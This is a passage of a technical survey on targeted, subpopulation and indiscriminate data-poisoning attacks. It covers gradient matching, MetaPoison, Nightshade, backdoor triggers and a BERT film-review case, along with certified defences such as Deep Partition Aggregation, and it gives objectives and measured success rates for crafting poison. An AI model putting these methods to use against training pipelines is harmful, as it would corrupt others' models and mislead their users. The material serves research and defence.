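where M is the number of networks, x_t the target, y_adv the wrong label, and η and β are step sizes. The average matters because the attacker doesn't know the victim's seed or when in training the victim will process a particular poisoned image. Huang and colleagues found that poison designed on a single network overfits to that network and fails to steer new ones.

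Two simulated training steps are too few to change the target's label. In one attack, Huang and colleagues tracked a version of the loss that is negative only when the network assigns the wrong label. As they designed the poison, the average of this loss after two simulated steps fell from about 9 to about 4, but never below zero. Victim networks trained on the finished images still misclassified the target, because small changes in the same direction add up over thousands of steps.

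The main MetaPoison experiments on CIFAR-10 covered ten targets for each pair of classes, with six victims trained from different seeds on each poisoned dataset. The attacker altered 500 of the 50,000 training images, an ε of about 1%. Across the architectures and class pairs, between 40% and 90% of victims gave the target the intended wrong label. The rate was 72% for getting a ResNet-20, a network with 20 layers, to classify target birds as dogs. Feature collision never succeeded in the same test. The victims trained for 200 passes over the data, far longer than any of the attacker's networks, so MetaPoison does not require the attacker to match the victim's length of training.

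Two further experiments isolate the effect of the seed. Huang and colleagues trained 72 victims at each of three poison levels, with the same bird as the target. No victim misclassified it without poison, and nearly all did when ε was about 5%. At 0.5%, the loss fluctuated around zero during training, so the outcome depended on the seed and on when training stopped. They then designed six sets of 500 poisoned images for this bird and trained 300 victims on each. All six sets produced nearly the same spread of losses, with about half of the victims misclassifying the bird, so the result depended on the victim's seed and hardly at all on the attacker's own random choices.

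### Aligning gradients

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimates that designing one set of MetaPoison images takes as much computation as 8,893 ordinary passes through the training data. The paper's own method, **gradient matching**, can work with a single trained network and does not simulate any training steps.

It starts from what a mislabeled copy of the target would do. If the victim trained on such a copy, each step would move the parameters in the direction that lowers the target's loss under the wrong label. A clean-label attacker cannot insert the copy, but he can look for correctly labelled images that move the parameters in nearly the same direction. Let g_t be the gradient for the target with the wrong label, and g_p the sum of the gradients for the poisoned images with their own labels:

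$$g_t=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x_t,y_{\text{adv}}),\qquad g_p=\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

The attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts the poisoned images, within a limit on each pixel, to minimize

$$\mathcal{B}(D_p,\theta)=1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The cosine does not depend on the gradients' lengths, which change so much during training that matching them throughout is infeasible. When Geiping and colleagues tried to match the lengths as well, the success rate fell from 91% to 61%.

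A standard bound from optimization explains why alignment should steer training. Write ℓ_t(θ) for the loss on the target with the wrong label. After a gradient step of size η on the training loss L,

$$\ell_t(\theta-\eta\nabla L)\;\le\;\ell_t(\theta)-\eta\,\|\nabla\ell_t\|\,\|\nabla L\|\cos\gamma+\eta^2M\,\|\nabla L\|^2$$

where γ is the angle between the two gradients and M now limits how quickly the gradient of ℓ_t can change. If cos γ is positive and the step is small enough, the second term outweighs the third. The victim then lowers ℓ_t just by training as usual. If the angle stays clearly below 90 degrees and the steps stay small enough, the gradient of ℓ_t shrinks to zero, so training approaches a stationary point of the attacker's objective. The argument doesn't require a convex loss.

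The bound requires more than the attacker can arrange, because the attacker aligns the gradients at one set of parameters and the victim passes through many others during training. The bound also depends on the gradient of the whole training loss, and about 99% of the images in that loss are clean. Geiping and colleagues therefore measured the alignment during training. With poison, the average cosine stayed positive throughout. Without poison, it started positive and then became negative, so ordinary training was pushing the target away from the wrong label. These measurements support the explanation for this network. However, a stationary point need not have a low loss.

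Geiping and colleagues drew ten random pairs of target and wrong label and trained eight new victims for each pair. With an ε of about 1% and pixel changes of up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, 90% of their attacks on ResNet-18 succeeded, with a standard error of four percentage points. When they tested MetaPoison, it succeeded in 42.5% of runs, but they used a deeper network than Huang and colleagues did in most of their experiments and left out the small colour shifts that MetaPoison normally adds.

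A perfect success rate can mislead if it was measured without data augmentation. When neither the attacker nor the victim used augmentation, all 80 attacks succeeded. When only the victim used it, the success rate fell to 32.5%. When the attacker also applied random flips and crops while designing the poison, the rate rose to 91%. Victims were trained with new seeds in all three tests, so the first attack was highly reliable across seeds, but only against victims that don't use augmentation, which is a very common part of training. MetaPoison's success rate fell less when victims used augmentation that the attack wasn't designed for.

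Overall accuracy fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points, a leverage of about 0.1, which is as low as the 2018 remark predicts.

Geiping and colleagues also attacked networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. With 0.05% of the training images altered (ε = 0.05%), the attack succeeded on eight of ten targets. They trained only one victim per target, so this experiment can't separate the influence of the seed from that of the target. The altered photographs all come from the class the attacker wants the target assigned to. That class is only about 0.1% of the data, so the attacker has to alter roughly half of it.

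### A common benchmark

Researchers had tested targeted attacks on different networks, with different limits on pixel changes, and often on only a few hand-picked classes. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) first reproduced several of these experiments with random targets, then changed one condition at a time. They ran 100 trials for most conditions, each using one of ten networks that differed only in random initialization. The table gives the success rates of two attacks that place poison near the target in feature space.

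| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 92% | 88% |
| Augmentation and the usual optimizer | 51% | below 20% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 4% | 88% (already used) |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255 | 7% | 80% |
| Features learned from a separate dataset | 16% | 100% |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |
| Mirror image of the target at test time | 7% | 40% |

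The original figures were reproducible, but they described a narrow set of conditions. Feature collision loses most of its success under nearly every change. The convex polytope attack still works under a tighter pixel limit and does even better when the features come from other data, but it usually fails against an unfamiliar architecture. Many of the attacks also fail if the target image is merely flipped (last row), which limits their practical use because an attacker usually can't control the angle from which, for example, his car is photographed.

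Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that the poisoning fraction does not determine success. When they kept 1% of the training images poisoned and increased the dataset from 500 to 50,000 images, the success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of feature collision rose from 46% to 78%. The ranking of two attacks at the same poisoning fraction can therefore reverse with dataset size.

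The benchmark fixes the training procedures, assigns targets and images to be poisoned at random, and limits pixel changes to 8 out of 255. In one part, the victim trains a new last layer on features learned from a separate dataset. In the other, the victim trains the whole network from scratch, starting with random parameters. The next table gives the from-scratch results. The CIFAR-10 results are averages over three architectures, of which the attacker knew only ResNet-18. The results for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, come from one architecture, which the attacker knew.

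| Attack | CIFAR-10 (ε ≈ 1%) | Tiny ImageNet (ε ≈ 0.25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 2.3% | 44% |
| Witches' Brew | 26% | 32% |

Witches' Brew is clearly the strongest of these attacks on CIFAR-10. Its success rate averages 26%, but varies from 45% on ResNet-18 to 25% on a second architecture and 8% on VGG11. Even the ResNet-18 figure is half the 90% that Geiping and colleagues measured. The benchmark allows half the pixel change, trains victims five times as long and uses different targets than they did, so no single difference can be identified as the cause of the drop.

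Goldblum and colleagues conclude from the Tiny ImageNet results that Bullseye Polytope outperforms Witches' Brew on that dataset. The evidence is weak, because in 25 trials Bullseye Polytope succeeded 11 times and Witches' Brew eight. Still, Bullseye Polytope did far better than its CIFAR-10 results would suggest, possibly because the 250 poisoned images make up half of a class on Tiny ImageNet, while the 500 on CIFAR-10 make up a tenth.

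Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the ten CIFAR-10 class names to judge how much of a class an outsider could realistically control. The most common source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. The CIFAR-10 experiments fall within that range, but those on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet are well outside it.

Attacks also worked less often on a commercial training service that hid its architecture and settings. At one poison level, MetaPoison succeeded in a little over 15% of 20 attempts. Witches' Brew succeeded in one of five runs on a single target, although the wrong label was among the service's five most likely answers every time.

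### Why some targets are easier than others

Huang and colleagues had noticed that success varied widely between photographs of the same class, and they thought the choice of photograph mattered more than the choice of classes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured this variation with gradient matching. They attacked 100 airplane photographs from CIFAR-10 with each of the nine wrong labels, and trained eight victim networks for every combination of photograph and label.

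The average success rate was 79%. If every combination of photograph and label had had that chance in every run, about 15% of them would have succeeded all eight times, and about 1% would have succeeded three times or fewer. In fact, 59% succeeded all eight times and 17% succeeded three times or fewer. Most of the variation is therefore between combinations, not between seeds.

Xu and colleagues suspected that photographs which are easy to classify are hard to poison. They trained 100 networks on clean data for 40 passes each and recorded the prediction for every test photograph after each pass. Their measure, **ergodic prediction accuracy** (EPA), is the share of correct predictions over all networks and passes:

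$$\text{EPA}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\}$$

where f_{m,n} is network m after pass n, and y_t is the correct label. They then attacked the 50 photographs with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class, training 72,000 victims in total. For airplanes, the attack succeeded in 47% of runs on the high-EPA photographs and 94% on the low-EPA ones. Part of this difference exaggerates the attacker's power, because clean networks already misclassify some low-EPA photographs most of the time. One car had an EPA of under 3%.

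The gap also exists among photographs that a trained network classifies with confidence. In one test, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on photographs with an average EPA of 99.6%, and 91% of the time on those with an EPA of 92.5%. The network's average confidence in the correct label was above 99.8% in both groups. How often the prediction wavered during training was therefore a better guide to an attack's success than the network's final confidence.

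Xu and colleagues compared ten very hard targets with ten very easy ones and found that more poison did not close the gap in attack success. Raising ε from about 1% to 5% increased success on the hard targets only from 64% to 73%, while 0.1% was enough for 70% on the easy ones.

EPA is a much weaker predictor of attack success for ordinary targets. Among 200 randomly chosen airplane photographs, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, so it accounts for about 2% of the variation. For Bullseye Polytope the correlation was −0.51. The pattern did not hold on Tiny ImageNet, where in one test the lowest-EPA targets were the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images and predictions during training are noisy.

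EPA also doesn't account for which wrong label the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues therefore computed the gradient for the target with the wrong label, which gradient matching is designed to imitate, and measured how large a single step along it would make a clean network assign that label. For ships, the easiest wrong label needed an average step of 0.085 and attacks succeeded 93% of the time, while the hardest needed 0.119 and attacks succeeded 67% of the time. For horses, attacks succeeded more often on the label that needed the larger step, so the measure gives some information about success but is not a reliable predictor.

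### Where the reliability comes from

Geiping and colleagues tested almost directly whether resemblance to the target makes an attack reliable. In each comparison, they kept the network, augmentation and pixel limit fixed and changed only the objective the attacker minimizes. On ResNet-18, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of runs, Bullseye Polytope's objective in 3.75% and feature collision in 1.25%. On a six-layer network with a looser pixel limit, the rates were 86%, 79% and 53%, respectively. Attacks that rely on resemblance in feature space can therefore succeed against a shallow network trained from scratch, but they almost always failed against the deeper one.

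MetaPoison's poisoned images do not lie near the target. In a fine-tuning experiment, Huang and colleagues found that the poisoned images were outside the target's class in feature space, and that the target had crossed the class boundary after training. They also poisoned photographs of birds, left them labelled as birds, and caused a different bird to be misclassified. Because the poison carried the target's own label, it can't have worked as a mislabeled neighbour. All 20 victim models made the error, as did 19 of 20 in the same experiment with airplanes. These attacks needed an ε of about 11%, and any wrong label counted as a success.

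Gradient matching does retain a broader kind of resemblance. Consider only the last layer of a network with two classes. The gradient for a point with the wrong label is −(1 − p)φ(x), where φ(x) stands for its features and p is the probability that the network gives to that label. The gradients are perfectly aligned when

$$\phi(x_t)\;\propto\;\sum_{i}(1-p_i)\,\phi(x_i)$$

with a positive factor, where the sum runs over the poisoned images. The target's features then point in the same direction as a weighted average of theirs, which is close to the condition behind the convex polytope attack. Gradient matching extends the comparison to the parameters of every layer. Two images can look different and have different features in the last layer, and still be alike in how they change the network. This likeness is what the successful attack relies on.

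Averaging over simulated runs is essential for MetaPoison. Its poison was ineffective when crafted with one network instead of 24, and restarting the networks with new random parameters raised success from 51% to 60% over 100 victims. Averaging is much less important for gradient matching. When Geiping and colleagues ran their attack on the Schwarzschild benchmark, using four networks instead of one raised the average success rate from 30% to 33%. Using two networks of each of the three architectures raised the rate on VGG11 from 8% to 35%. For this attack, averaging over seeds adds little, but averaging over architectures or augmentations helps the poison work under conditions that one network does not represent.

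All of these attacks aimed at a single image, so this modest goal cannot explain why one works and another fails. It does make success easier. When Geiping and colleagues used the same amount of poison for several targets at once, the success rate per target fell. Changing a single prediction may also require only a small change in the parameters, as the easy targets in Xu and colleagues' study suggest.

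Targeted attacks can therefore tolerate much of the randomness of non-convex training, but the most reliable ones do so by modelling how training responds to the poison. An attacker can extend the same calculation to many targets by replacing the gradient for one image with the average gradient for many, but a small set of poisoned images may not be enough to affect them all.

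## From one test point to many

At 50 poisoned images per target, attacking all 10,000 images of a test set separately would take 500,000 poisoned images, ten times the size of a 50,000-image training set. The figure of 50 is realistic, since Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, also say that a single target requires about 50 points when the victim trains every layer.

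The combined leverage of such attacks stays at 0.1 unless targets share poisoned points. Suppose each target needs m poisoned points and each point serves s targets. With n clean training points and N test points,

$$\text{leverage} = \frac{s}{m}\cdot\frac{n}{N}$$

For the sizes above and m = 50, the leverage is 0.1s, so each poisoned image would have to serve 70 targets to match the leverage of 7 on the Enron emails.

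### Sharing poisoned points between targets

When an attacker uses gradient matching on several targets at once, by aligning the poison with their average gradient, the result depends on how similar the targets are. If T gradients have the same length and every pair has a cosine of c, then poison aligned perfectly with their average has a cosine of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(T-1)c}{T}}$$

with each one. For 30 unrelated targets (c = 0), this is only 0.18. For 30 targets with c = 0.5, it is 0.72.

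Jagielski and colleagues tested the attack with 30 targets at once, using 500 altered CIFAR-10 images (ε ≈ 1%). They chose the targets either at random from one class or from one cluster, a group of images in that class with similar features. For each way of choosing targets, they ran 24 attacks and trained eight networks per attack. The networks misclassified 7.2% of the random targets and 13.4% of the clustered ones. Geiping and colleagues had succeeded about 90% of the time with a single target and a similar set-up.

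The success rate per target fell sharply, but the number of errors rose. The attack with one target caused 0.9 errors on average, the attack on 30 random targets 2.2, and the attack on 30 clustered targets 4.0. In the most vulnerable cluster, networks got 95% of the targets wrong, or about 28 images. This is a leverage of only 0.3, even if a clean network would have classified all of them correctly.

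Sharing poison across test points works much better when the victim trains only the last layer. Koh and Liang changed a single training photograph and flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 photographs of the same dog (53%). Jagielski and colleagues repeated the attack on ten random and ten clustered sets of 30 dog photographs. The attack failed completely on several sets. The five most successful attacks on random sets had an average success rate of 24%, compared with 60% for the five most successful on clustered sets.

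Aghakhani and colleagues adapted Bullseye Polytope to an attacker who knows which object he wants misclassified but not the angle from which a camera will see it. Instead of centring the poisoned points on the features of one photograph, their attack centres them on the average features of several:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi\big(x_p^{(j)}\big)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\phi\big(x_t^{(i)}\big)$$

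One experiment used photographs of cars on a turntable, taken every three or four degrees, and tested the attack on angles it had not used. With five poisoned images and frozen features, using five views instead of one raised the success rate by more than 16 percentage points, to 49.6%. Each car has about 100 views, so five poisoned images caused roughly 50 errors. When the victim fine-tuned the whole network, using five views instead of one raised the success rate by 12 points.

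The views of one car have similar features, so their average is a good target for poisoned points. This is not true of a varied test set. If two test inputs have the feature values −5 and 5, their average is 0, and poisoned points gathered around 0 may not cause an error on either. An attacker who wants errors across the whole test set would have to divide it into groups of similar inputs and attack each group.

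### Attacking a subpopulation

Jagielski and colleagues developed the **subpopulation attack** for use against one such group. According to *Fragile Giants* (2024), it differs from a targeted attack by aiming at a distribution of inputs instead of a known list. The attacker wants errors on future members of the group and as few as possible elsewhere.

In the main version, the attacker trains his own network on data similar to the victim's and uses its features to divide the data into 100 clusters. He picks a cluster, takes examples from his own data that belong to it, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the victim's training set. He does not need to know the victim's training data. The labels are visibly wrong, so this is easier for the attacker than clean-label poisoning.

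Let s be the cluster's share of the clean data, and suppose the attacker adds α poisoned points for every clean point in the cluster, so that ε = αs. If the error rises by A inside the cluster and by B elsewhere, then

$$\text{leverage}=\frac{sA+(1-s)B}{\alpha s}=\frac{A}{\alpha}+\frac{(1-s)B}{\alpha s}$$

The first term is the leverage from errors inside the cluster. With one poisoned point per clean point (α = 1), it can't exceed 1. The table gives average results for the five worst-hit clusters at α = 1 and the leverage calculated from those results. The small network started from random parameters, and the other victims were pretrained networks with every layer fine-tuned.

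| Data and network | Poisoned points | ε | Rise in error inside cluster | Rise elsewhere | Leverage, cluster only | Leverage, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 121 | 0.48% | 32.7 points | 1.4 points | 0.33 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 181 | 0.72% | 61.6 points | 1.3 points | 0.62 | 2.4 |
| Faces, VGG-16 | 38 | 0.54% | 38.5 points | 2.9 points | 0.39 | 5.7 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 136 | 1.1% | 12.9 points | 0.5 points | 0.13 | 0.6 |

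The attack on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16 has about six times the leverage of a 50-image attack that always hits its single target, even if only errors inside the cluster count. Doubling the poison in this attack raised the error in these clusters by only one percentage point. The highest leverage inside any single cluster was 0.85, when the attacker added half as many poisoned points as there were clean ones.

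The surprisingly high values in the last column are weak evidence of high leverage. A rise in error of one or two percentage points outside the cluster outweighs the entire effect inside it, and ordinary variation between training runs could produce such a rise. In one experiment with film reviews, accuracy outside the clusters improved slightly. Jagielski and colleagues also selected the clusters that did worst after poisoning, which favours training runs that went badly overall. To separate the effect of the poison from chance, they would have needed to retrain each network repeatedly with and without it.

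The damage depends heavily on which group the attacker targets. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the rise was 32.7 points for clusters based on the last layer's features and 18.7 for clusters based on raw pixels. Against VGG-16, clusters based on a different network's features produced a rise of about 16 points instead of 62. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that groups in the Adult census data still differ widely in vulnerability when the attacker controls the features as well as the labels. An indiscriminate attacker would have to attack average groups too, so results for the worst-hit clusters overstate what such an attacker could achieve.

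Attacking all 100 clusters at α = 1 would take as many poisoned examples as there are clean ones. Better-designed examples could reduce that number. When the victim trained only the last layer of a face classifier, designing them with influence functions raised the damage from 8.4 to 38.6 points at α = 1. When the victim trained the whole network, influence functions were too slow to run, and a faster approximation did less damage than plain mislabeling.

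### Many concepts in one image generator

The closest published case of targeted attacks adding up to general damage involves image generators. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) attacks diffusion models, which learn from captioned pictures to generate images from text prompts. The attacker picks a concept, such as "dog", and tries to make the model draw something else, such as a cat. As in feature collision, the attacker slightly alters photographs of dogs so that their features match those of cat pictures, and leaves the captions correct.

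Training sets for these models are huge, but few of the images concern any one concept. In a collection of 600 million captioned images, the word "dog" applies to about 0.1%. The attacker only has to outweigh the images related to the targeted concept. When Shan and colleagues trained a model from scratch on a million images, a 90% success rate required poisoned images equal in number to about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. A clean model draws the wrong thing less than 8% of the time, so the failure rate rises by more than 80 percentage points. If users' prompts mention concepts about as often as the training captions do, the formula for subpopulations gives a leverage of about 40.

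This is far above anything in the classifier experiments, where attackers needed about as many poisoned points as clean ones. Shan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the clean data. Photographs of dogs vary so much in composition and caption that their effects on training partly cancel, while the effects of the poisoned images add up. An experiment with plain mislabeled pictures supports this explanation. Adding 500 of them, 22% of the average 2,260 clean images per concept, produced a 77% failure rate. The model and its data are therefore easier to poison than an image classifier, even without optimized images.

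The damage also spreads to related concepts. Shan and colleagues poisoned single concepts in Stable Diffusion XL, a pretrained model that the victim updates with new data. With 100 poisoned images, the model failed on 85% of prompts for the poisoned concept, 76% for its five nearest neighbours, 69% for the next 13 and 22% for the next 52. For the remaining 1,929 concepts the rate was 5%, no higher than for a clean model. If all 2,000 concepts count equally, the average failure rate rose by about 1.1 percentage points. They give the number of clean images in the update as 100,000 in the main text and 50,000 in the appendix, so the leverage is about 11 by the first figure and about 5 by the second.

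They then poisoned many randomly chosen concepts at once, with 100 images each, and tested the model on 20,000 general prompts. The table lists two measures of quality. The alignment score, which another model computes, measures how well an image matches its prompt. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs from real ones, so lower is better.

| Poisoned concepts | ε (100,000 or 50,000 clean images) | Alignment score | FID |
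|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 10% or 20% | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 | 25% or 50% | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 | 50% or 100% | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| Random noise instead of images | – | 0.20 | 49.4 |

With 250 poisoned concepts, the model also produced visibly worse pictures for prompts that no attack targeted, such as "a person" or "seashell". Its alignment score fell about 70% of the way to that of random noise. Poisoning 500 concepts did similar damage to the model trained from scratch on a million images, with an ε of only 5%.

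The effects of these attacks do not simply add up. If each of 100 concepts caused 1.1 points of damage and none of it overlapped, the model would fail on every prompt, but its alignment score fell less than halfway to the level of noise. Still, the model also did worse on prompts outside the attacked concepts, which separate attacks on separate targets would not explain. Shan and colleagues suggest that the concepts share coarse visual features and that the mismatched examples damage the part of the model that links words to images, but they leave the cause to later research.

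Nightshade is therefore evidence that a method for attacking one concept can produce indiscriminate damage, at least in an image generator. It does not show whether the same is true of classifiers, because image quality has no direct equivalent in classification error and most of the experiments poisoned an update to a pretrained model. The main results also assume that the attacker has the clean version of the victim's model. When the attacker used a different model to design 200 poisoned images for one concept, success rates ranged from 72% to 90%.

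### Why backdoors reach many inputs

A backdoor attacker can cause errors on any number of inputs with one set of poisoned points because he also changes the inputs at test time. Goldblum and colleagues divide poisoning attacks into those that need access only to the training data and those that also need access to test inputs.

To illustrate the difference, we can add a second input b to the one-weight model, where b is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The model now predicts the sign of wx + vb. The clean data are the same 100 points as before, all with b = 0. The attacker adds three points at x = 1 with the trigger and the label −1. The weights w = 1 and v = −2 classify all 103 points correctly. Without the trigger, the model makes no mistakes. With it, wx + vb is −1 at x = 1 and −3 at x = −1, so the model labels every input −1.

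Unlike in the indiscriminate attack, the poisoned points do not have to be far away, because every clean point has b = 0 and therefore no effect on v. The attacker has introduced a new direction that only he uses, and he moves inputs along it at test time. A targeted or indiscriminate attacker can't move the test inputs, so he has to change the model's predictions where the clean data already are.

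A backdoor that works perfectly has zero leverage by definition, because it leaves the error on ordinary test data unchanged. An attack that reaches many inputs may also need a large poisoning fraction. Jagielski and colleagues say backdoor attacks typically need 10% or 20% of the training data, though attacks on language models can need far less. Clean-label backdoors can also fail. In the from-scratch benchmark on CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues list average success rates of 1% and 2.7% for two of them, no better than the attacks based on feature collision.

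### One poisoned set, or a fresh one for each target

Learning theory can compare targeted and indiscriminate attackers without specifying how they design their points. What matters is the order of choice. An indiscriminate attacker fixes one poisoned set, and the victim's model then faces all test points. In the theory of targeted attacks, known as instance-targeted poisoning, the attacker learns the test point x first and can choose a fresh set D_p(x) for it. Therefore

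$$\max_{D_p}\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{err}(x;D_p)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{D_p(x)}\text{err}(x;D_p(x))\Big]$$

where err is 1 if the trained model gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. The left side is the average error from the best single set. The right side is the share of test points that the attacker could get misclassified if he attacked them one at a time, each in a separate training run.

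The gap can be large. Suppose that ten rare inputs each make up 1% of the clean data, and the victim's model gives each input its most common label in the training set. The attacker can change the prediction on any one of the ten with slightly more than 1% poison, all of it copies of that input with the wrong label. The error is 1% if he has to fix the poison in advance, but 10% if he can choose it after seeing the test point, because all ten inputs are then vulnerable.

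Kearns and Li analysed the indiscriminate case in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988). In their model, an attacker replaces each training example with probability η and knows everything about the learner. They proved that, except in trivial cases, no learner can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η). The attacker can pick a region containing that share of the clean distribution and add an equal number of points there with the opposite label, so the learner can't tell which labels are genuine. Since η is the poisoned share of the whole training set, η/(1 − η) is the poisoning fraction ε, and the bound amounts to a leverage of 1.

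A learner that minimizes mistakes can also come close to this limit. If a perfect classifier exists, the chosen model misclassifies at most a share ε of the clean training points, because of the cap on leverage from the convex case. With enough data, its error rate on test points is about the same as on the clean training points.

The amount of data needed depends on the **VC dimension**, a measure of how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. A threshold on a line, with the positive side fixed, has a VC dimension of 1, since it can give one point either label but can't label two points in every way. Linear classifiers with p features and a constant term have a VC dimension of p + 1.

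For instance-targeted attacks, the VC dimension also determines the error itself. *Learning and Certification under Instance-Targeted Poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) showed that learning remains possible if the number of poisoned points grows more slowly than the training set. If the number grows in proportion to the training set, the attacker may be able to push the error to 100%. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke et al., 2022) showed that if the class contains a perfect classifier and the attacker controls a share η of the training set, the best guaranteed error is dη up to a constant factor, where d is the VC dimension.

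The example with rare inputs explains the factor d. A class with VC dimension ten can give ten rare inputs any labels, so knowing nine of the labels doesn't help predict the tenth. The attacker can overturn the prediction on each input separately, and the shares of test data vulnerable to attack add up. These shares don't add up when the poisoned set is fixed, and the error stays near η for any d.

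If no model in the class is perfect, the guarantees are weaker. Hanneke and colleagues proved that a deterministic learner can't guarantee an error close to the best model's. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) showed that a randomized learner can, with an extra error proportional to √(dη). For d = 10 and η = 0.1%, √(dη) is 10%, compared with 1% for dη. This learner is a theoretical construction, so the result does not imply that the random seed in ordinary training offers similar protection.

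These bounds are nearly uninformative for neural networks. Geiping and colleagues note that deep networks can fit arbitrary training data. If a network can fit every possible labeling of 50,000 images, its VC dimension is at least 50,000. Poisoning one of those images then makes dη at least 1, so the theory can't rule out that every test point is vulnerable to a single poisoned image. In experiments, targeted attackers usually need many more.

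### Counting the points needed to flip one prediction

A victim can get a meaningful guarantee by changing the training method. In **Deep Partition Aggregation**, which Levine and Feizi introduced in a 2020 paper of that name, the victim divides the training data into k parts using a fixed rule that assigns each example based only on its own content. The victim then trains one network on each part and takes a vote among their predictions. An added point enters only one part, so it can change only one vote, however the attacker designs it.

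Suppose that 31 of 50 networks vote "frog" and the runner-up, "ship", gets 12 votes. Each poisoned point can at most turn one frog vote into a ship vote, which reduces the lead of 19 by two. After nine poisoned points, "frog" still leads by one vote. In general, if the top two labels have v₁ and v₂ votes, the prediction is safe from

$$\left\lfloor\frac{v_1-v_2-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

added points, or one more if the rule for ties favours the leading label. The argument makes no assumption about the networks' loss, so it holds for non-convex training too.

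Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added training images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. The defense lowers the victim's accuracy because each network is trained on only a fraction of the data.

The certificate applies to each prediction separately, so it covers an attacker who chooses a different set of poisoned images for each target. It also covers an indiscriminate attacker, but the bound is very loose. On CIFAR-10, it guarantees that nine poisoned images can't reduce accuracy below 50%. Nine images are only 0.018% of the training set, so even a fall from 60% to 50% would mean a leverage of more than 500. The guarantee can't exclude such a fall, since each poisoned image may corrupt one network's votes on many test images.

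Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed a general limit on such defences in *Lethal Dose Conjecture*. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict a test point accurately, and the victim has N. They conjecture that no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned points, up to a constant factor. If 500 examples are enough and the victim has 50,000, the limit is on the order of 100.

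Voting shows why a learner should be able to tolerate about N/n poisoned points. The victim can divide the data into N/n parts, each large enough to give the right answer, and the attacker must corrupt a sizable share of them to change the vote. But once the training set contains N/n poisoned points, a random sample of n points includes about one of them, so even samples that small are not reliably clean. Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several simple tasks but not in general. They also doubled the certified number of points on CIFAR-10 just by using better data augmentation, as one would expect if a more data-efficient learner is harder to poison.

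Like the certificate, the conjecture concerns one prediction at a time, and it does not specify whether the points that flip one prediction also flip others. Jagielski and colleagues proved a result about whole groups, for learners that decide each group's label only from training points in that group. If n is now the size of the training set and the data consist of k groups, an attacker needs at most n/k poisoned points to mislead such a learner about one of them. Misleading it about every group this way takes about n points, a leverage of around 1. Real networks do not fit the assumption exactly. In the experiments, no group fell to zero accuracy, even with two poisoned points for every clean one.

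A network trained in the usual way minimizes a surrogate loss rather than the number of mistakes, so the limit of 1 that holds for minimizing mistakes does not apply to it. It also does not decide each group separately, because all its predictions depend on the same parameters. One poisoned set could therefore do more damage than the theory allows for ideal learners. An attacker would still have to find that set, and these theorems assume that he has unlimited computing power.

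## Indiscriminate attacks computed through network training

An attacker can build a poisoned set that lowers accuracy across a whole test set by starting from ordinary images and adjusting them in small steps. Each step requires an estimate of how a slight change in the poison would affect the victim's trained network. Influence functions estimate this reliably for linear classifiers but not for deep networks. Lu and colleagues therefore changed the poison while the network was training. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, later computed the effect exactly by differentiating through an entire training run, and their attack did much more damage.

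### Attacker and victim as leader and follower

Lu and colleagues treat poisoning as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The attacker leads by choosing the poisoned points D_p, and the victim follows by training parameters θ on the clean and poisoned data. The attacker knows the clean training data, the network and the training procedure, but not the test set. He sets aside 30% of the clean data as a validation set and tries to raise the network's loss on it.

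Their algorithm, **Total Gradient Descent Ascent** (TGDA), alternates between the two players. For each step that the attacker takes to raise the validation loss, the victim takes 20 training steps. The validation set contains no poisoned points, so its loss depends on them only through θ. The attacker needs the total derivative, which takes this indirect effect into account:

$$\mathrm{D}_{D_p}L_{\text{val}}=-\,\nabla^2_{D_p\theta}L_{\text{train}}\;H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}},\qquad H=\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}L_{\text{train}}$$

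This formula also appears in the influence attack, where the attacker retrains the model fully before each step. In TGDA, he applies it to whatever parameters the victim has reached so far, and training continues from there. Lu and colleagues also relate TGDA to the back-gradient attack, which follows the poison's effect through a fixed number of training steps. That method becomes TGDA as the number of steps goes to infinity.

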